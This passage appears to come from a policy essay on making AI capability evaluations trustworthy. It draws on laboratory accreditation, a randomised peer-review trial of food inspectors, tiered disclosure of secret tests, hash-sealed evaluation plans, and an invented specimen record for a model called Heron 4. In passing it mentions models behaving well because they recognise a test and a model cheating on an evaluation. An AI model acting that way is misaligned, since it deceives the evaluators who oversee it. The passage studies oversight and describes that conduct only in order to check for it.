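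There is little published evidence on compliance. Outsiders can use STREAM as a rubric, but there seems to be no systematic count of how often evaluators follow AEF-1 or NIST's draft. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the nearest substitute, the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers averaged 40 points out of 100. Six major developers scored zero on basic information about their models, and none adequately disclosed how far test questions overlapped with training data. The index measures general openness, so it can't show whether any of these standards has improved evaluations.

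### What accreditation shows about a laboratory

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. A national accreditation body sends assessors to check whether a laboratory has competent staff, suitable equipment and safeguards for its impartiality. The laboratory must estimate the uncertainty of its measurements and keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work. It must also compare its results with those of other laboratories, for example through proficiency tests. Accreditation covers only the tests listed, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in soil isn't automatically accredited to measure pesticides in food.

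For AI evaluators, accreditation limited to specific kinds of test would address much of the inconsistency between harnesses and some of the risk of capture. The limited scope would also be useful because a body could earn accreditation for hacking tests without implying that it understood medicine. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme of this kind for AI auditors, with tiers, specialist endorsements and a separate body that could withdraw a poor auditor's accreditation.

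Validity is harder to check. The standard requires a laboratory to validate any method it develops and show that the method suits its intended use, but assessors can judge this only against the available evidence. A soil laboratory can buy a sample with a certified amount of lead, but nobody can supply a model with a certified ability to help build a weapon. Models with planted faults might serve as references for some narrower traits. A laboratory could therefore be accredited for scoring a multiple-choice biology exam accurately even if nobody knew whether high scores mean that a model would help an attacker.

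Forensic examiners have also drawn invalid inferences from accurate measurements. For decades the FBI compared trace elements in bullets, and its examiners sometimes testified that two bullets had come from the same box. In 2004, a committee of the US National Research Council found that the chemical measurements were sound but the evidence did not support such testimony. The FBI ended the practice a year later. Better instruments or stricter record-keeping would not have fixed the examiners' faulty inference.

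Accreditation doesn't guarantee that every verdict is right. The District of Columbia's crime laboratory was accredited when its examiners linked two killings to one gun. Outside experts working for prosecutors later re-examined the evidence and disputed that finding, and in 2021 the accreditation body suspended the laboratory.

### Daniel Ho's trial in King County

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, ran a randomised trial that offers the best evidence on whether a procedure can make officials more consistent. Working with the health department of King County, Washington, researchers randomly assigned half of the county's food-safety inspectors to peer review, while the other half worked as before (Ho 2017, *Does Peer Review Work?*).

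For 16 weeks, each inspector in the programme spent one day a week inspecting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague, and the two took turns leading. Each scored violations separately, and then they discussed their differences. The group also met weekly, and the department wrote guidance and designed training on the most disputed parts of the health code.

*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that pairs of food inspectors observing identical conditions cited major items differently in 60 per cent of inspections, even when they agreed about the risks from the food. In Seattle, for example, two inspectors watched a kitchen make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether to cite it. The 60 per cent figure is a share of inspections, not the rate of disagreement on each item of the code.

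Ho compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of both groups carried out alone. Peer review increased the number of violations that inspectors detected and scored by 17 to 19 per cent. Ho attributes the rise to inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations, so the spread between inspectors narrowed. He is more cautious about consistency than about detection, writing that peer review "appeared to" decrease variability, and Ho and Elias add that substantial variability remained. The county kept peer review and extended it to all its food inspectors, who now do it every month or two.

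Random assignment makes it likely that the programme caused the change. Ho measured inspections that people carried out alone, so the effect wasn't just good behaviour in front of a colleague. But the trial combined joint visits, weekly meetings and new guidance, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. It also had no independent record of each restaurant's actual violations. More citations probably meant fewer missed hazards, since lenient inspectors had been overlooking violations their colleagues cited, but inspectors could in principle have converged on citing too much.

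King County later began posting ratings at restaurants. After 18 months, Ho and Elias saw no appreciable effect on foodborne illness. Inspectors had started to cite fewer critical violations, but independent contractors who checked kitchens found no matching improvement. The inspectors seem to have become more lenient once a citation could hurt a restaurant's public rating. AI evaluators might react the same way if their verdicts could block a release worth billions. Ho and Elias also found that officials who had backed the ratings wanted positive results, and that a fixed analysis plan prevented a search for them.

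The trial applies best to labelling transcripts. Two reviewers can label the same record of an agent's behaviour separately and compare their reasons, as the inspectors did. Their disputes would be similar too, because reviewers may agree about what an agent did but disagree about whether it counts as dangerous under the rule. There are also enough transcripts to measure an effect. A frontier evaluator might complete only a few dozen full evaluations a year, compared with 28,000 inspections in the trial, so a trial of whole evaluations could easily miss an improvement as large as the one the inspectors showed.

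Peer discussion carries over less well to separate institutes. King County's inspectors shared an employer and a health code, and they could watch each other work. Evaluators in different countries may have different harnesses and contracts that forbid them to discuss what they saw. Peer discussion would also do little about a model that behaves well because it recognises the test.

*Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (Ho and Ouellette, 2020) reports another field experiment, on scientific peer review of patent applications, that gives further reason for caution. Peer review led examiners to cite more scientific literature and made them less likely to grant an application at first, but the effects were much weaker and the costs much higher than earlier work had suggested. An AI institute could begin with a small, inexpensive randomised trial among its own transcript reviewers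 to test whether the King County result holds in its work.

### Checking a secret test

Some tests have to stay secret, because a full description could help an attacker or let a developer train on the questions. The AI Security Institute says that how much evaluators should share is an open question. Outsiders can still check a lot if evaluators disclose different parts to different people.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three disclosure tiers for papers at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. In the public tier, anyone can see the prompts, code and scoring rules. In the controlled tier, a confidential panel or approved auditors see them, and the public gets a summary and reasons for the redactions. The restricted tier is for material that even a confidential reviewer can't see. A claim that rests on restricted evidence may appear as background, but it may not support a conclusion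 that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release.

The most valuable part of this proposal is the rule that ties the strength of a claim to the evidence that someone can review, because it gives evaluators a reason to disclose more. If governments adopted this rule, officials might still use a classified test of cyber ability that no outsider could review, but they couldn't cite it publicly as proof of safety. Evaluators could abuse the tiers by labelling embarrassing material as dangerous, so Vishwarupe and colleagues would let the confidential panel reject requests for secrecy.

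A cleared second reviewer is someone who did not run the test and who has security clearance or an equivalent agreement. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in its own report. The statement should list what the reviewer did and did not see, because "we reviewed the evaluation" could mean anything from reading a summary to repeating the test. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants as assessors could fill this role for American tests.

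Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect the developer's model better than the evaluator's questions. Questions sent to a closed model normally reach the developer's servers. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a programme called AITE that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. A body that runs such a test could publish a random quarter of its harmless questions after each round and write new ones to replace them. Outsiders could then judge the quality of the questions without seeing the ones still in use.

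A sealed plan lets evaluators prove later that they did not change their method. They run the plan through a hash function, which turns any document into a short fingerprint, and publish the fingerprint before testing. Changing even one comma in the plan would change the fingerprint, and finding another document with the same one is practically impossible. When the evaluators release the plan, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the published one. The evaluators should add a long random string to the plan before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who suspected that the threshold was 40, 50 or 60 could fingerprint all three versions and see which one matched.

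The fingerprint proves only that the text has not changed. An evaluator could seal one plan with a threshold of 40 and another with a threshold of 60, then open whichever suited the result. A public register that numbers every sealed plan and requires the evaluator to open all of them by a fixed date would expose this. If a plan is too dangerous ever to publish, a cleared reviewer could open it and confirm that it matches its fingerprint.

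### Delay, checklists and bad methods

Procedures take time, and models change quickly. Suppose a test takes 21 days, the developer has 7 days to reply, a second team needs another 21 days, and an appeal takes 14. Done in sequence, these steps take 63 days, slightly more than the two-month average gap between a laboratory's releases, so the verdict would become final at about the time the next model appeared. If models changed monthly, testing and reply alone would take 28 days, and the finding would be out of date almost immediately.

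Evaluators can avoid much of this delay by working in parallel. They could publish a provisional finding after the reply, mark it as not yet replicated, and let the second team continue. A late replication would still improve the method for the next model. Registration can be quick if most of a plan comes from a template. For small updates, testers could repeat a random sample of tasks and run the full test only if the results differed. Brundage and colleagues want findings to carry explicit conditions and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. This would help prevent people from applying an old report to a product that has since changed. An urgent warning about an immediate danger shouldn't wait for any of these steps.

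Testers can also let forms replace thinking, and may feel finished once they have filled in every box. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI auditing could become a checkbox exercise. Some evidence again comes from King County, where the health department introduced a checklist in 2005 for critical violations but not for the rest, as the Cato Institute recounts. Ho and two colleagues compared the two groups before and after the change and found no appreciable effect on what inspectors cited. Discussion between colleagues worked better there than the checklist, perhaps because inspectors already knew which items to look for and disagreed about how to apply them.

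A rigid plan would have been particularly harmful when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, because readers who saw only the score from METR's usual rule would not have learned how much the estimate depended on how METR treated cheating. Evaluators therefore need permission to depart from a plan and report unexpected findings, as long as they label those results and also give the result the plan required.

The most serious drawback of procedural rules is that they can make a bad method look respectable. If every institute registers and replicates a flawed test, such as the Intercode puzzle with the missing file, their agreement will make the wrong result seem more trustworthy. A body should therefore spend some of its replication budget on teams that design their own test for the same question. It should also compare its past verdicts with incidents after release, since those don't depend on its test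 harness.

### A specimen record

This record for an invented model, Heron 4, covers two deployment domains. Many of its entries follow the boundaries Kalkar and colleagues recommend for a verification record. The interval for the network test assumes that differences between tasks account for 60 per cent of the variation in results.

| Entry | Drug doses in a hospital | Attacks on a company network | What an outsider could verify |
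|---|---|---|---|
| Question and threshold | Are more than 0.5% of proposed doses seriously wrong? | Do more than 20% of attempts break into a simulated network? | Both |
| Reason for testing | Random draw from the year's releases | High score in a short screening test | The draw, if the body published its list; not the screening test |
| Model | Build 4.1.7 with public safeguards | Build 4.1.7 with refusals removed | Only that the developer and both teams signed for the same build |
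| Setting | Adult inpatients; a pharmacist approves each dose | Command line; no human help | The hospital's setup; only a general description of the network |
| Plan | Published 2 March | Sealed 2 March; opens 2 September | The hospital plan now; the network plan in September |
| Access | 15 days, as requested | 12 of 15 days; no training logs | The signed access letter, but not informal delays |
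| Runs | 4,000 orders, one run each | 100 tasks, five runs each | Hospital logs without patient details; network totals only |
| Result | 0.20% (95% interval 0.09 to 0.39%) | 30% (95% interval 23 to 37%) | The hospital calculation; the network result only through a cleared reviewer |
| Verdict | Below threshold: whole interval under 0.5% | Above threshold: whole interval over 20% | Whether each verdict follows from the reported result |
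| Departures from plan | None | Three tasks removed because files were missing; 29% if they count as failures | The hospital entry now; the network entry in September |
| Earlier decision | Heron 3: 1.0% (0.7 to 1.4%), above threshold | Heron 3: 24% (17 to 31%), inconclusive | That the body applied the same rule to both versions |
| Developer's reply | Corrected one unit; serious errors fell from 9 to 8 | Disputes the harness; two details redacted | The full hospital reply; the redacted network reply |
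| Second team | 1 serious error in 400 orders drawn at random | 35% on 20 tasks with its own harness | The hospital test, with the public code and access to the build; only a signed statement for the network |
| Appeal | None by the deadline | Developer's appeal pending; finding stays public | Both, from the public register |
| Expiry | New build, different patients or 90 days | New build or 90 days; the warning also applies to other domains | The dates, and any new build that the developer announces |
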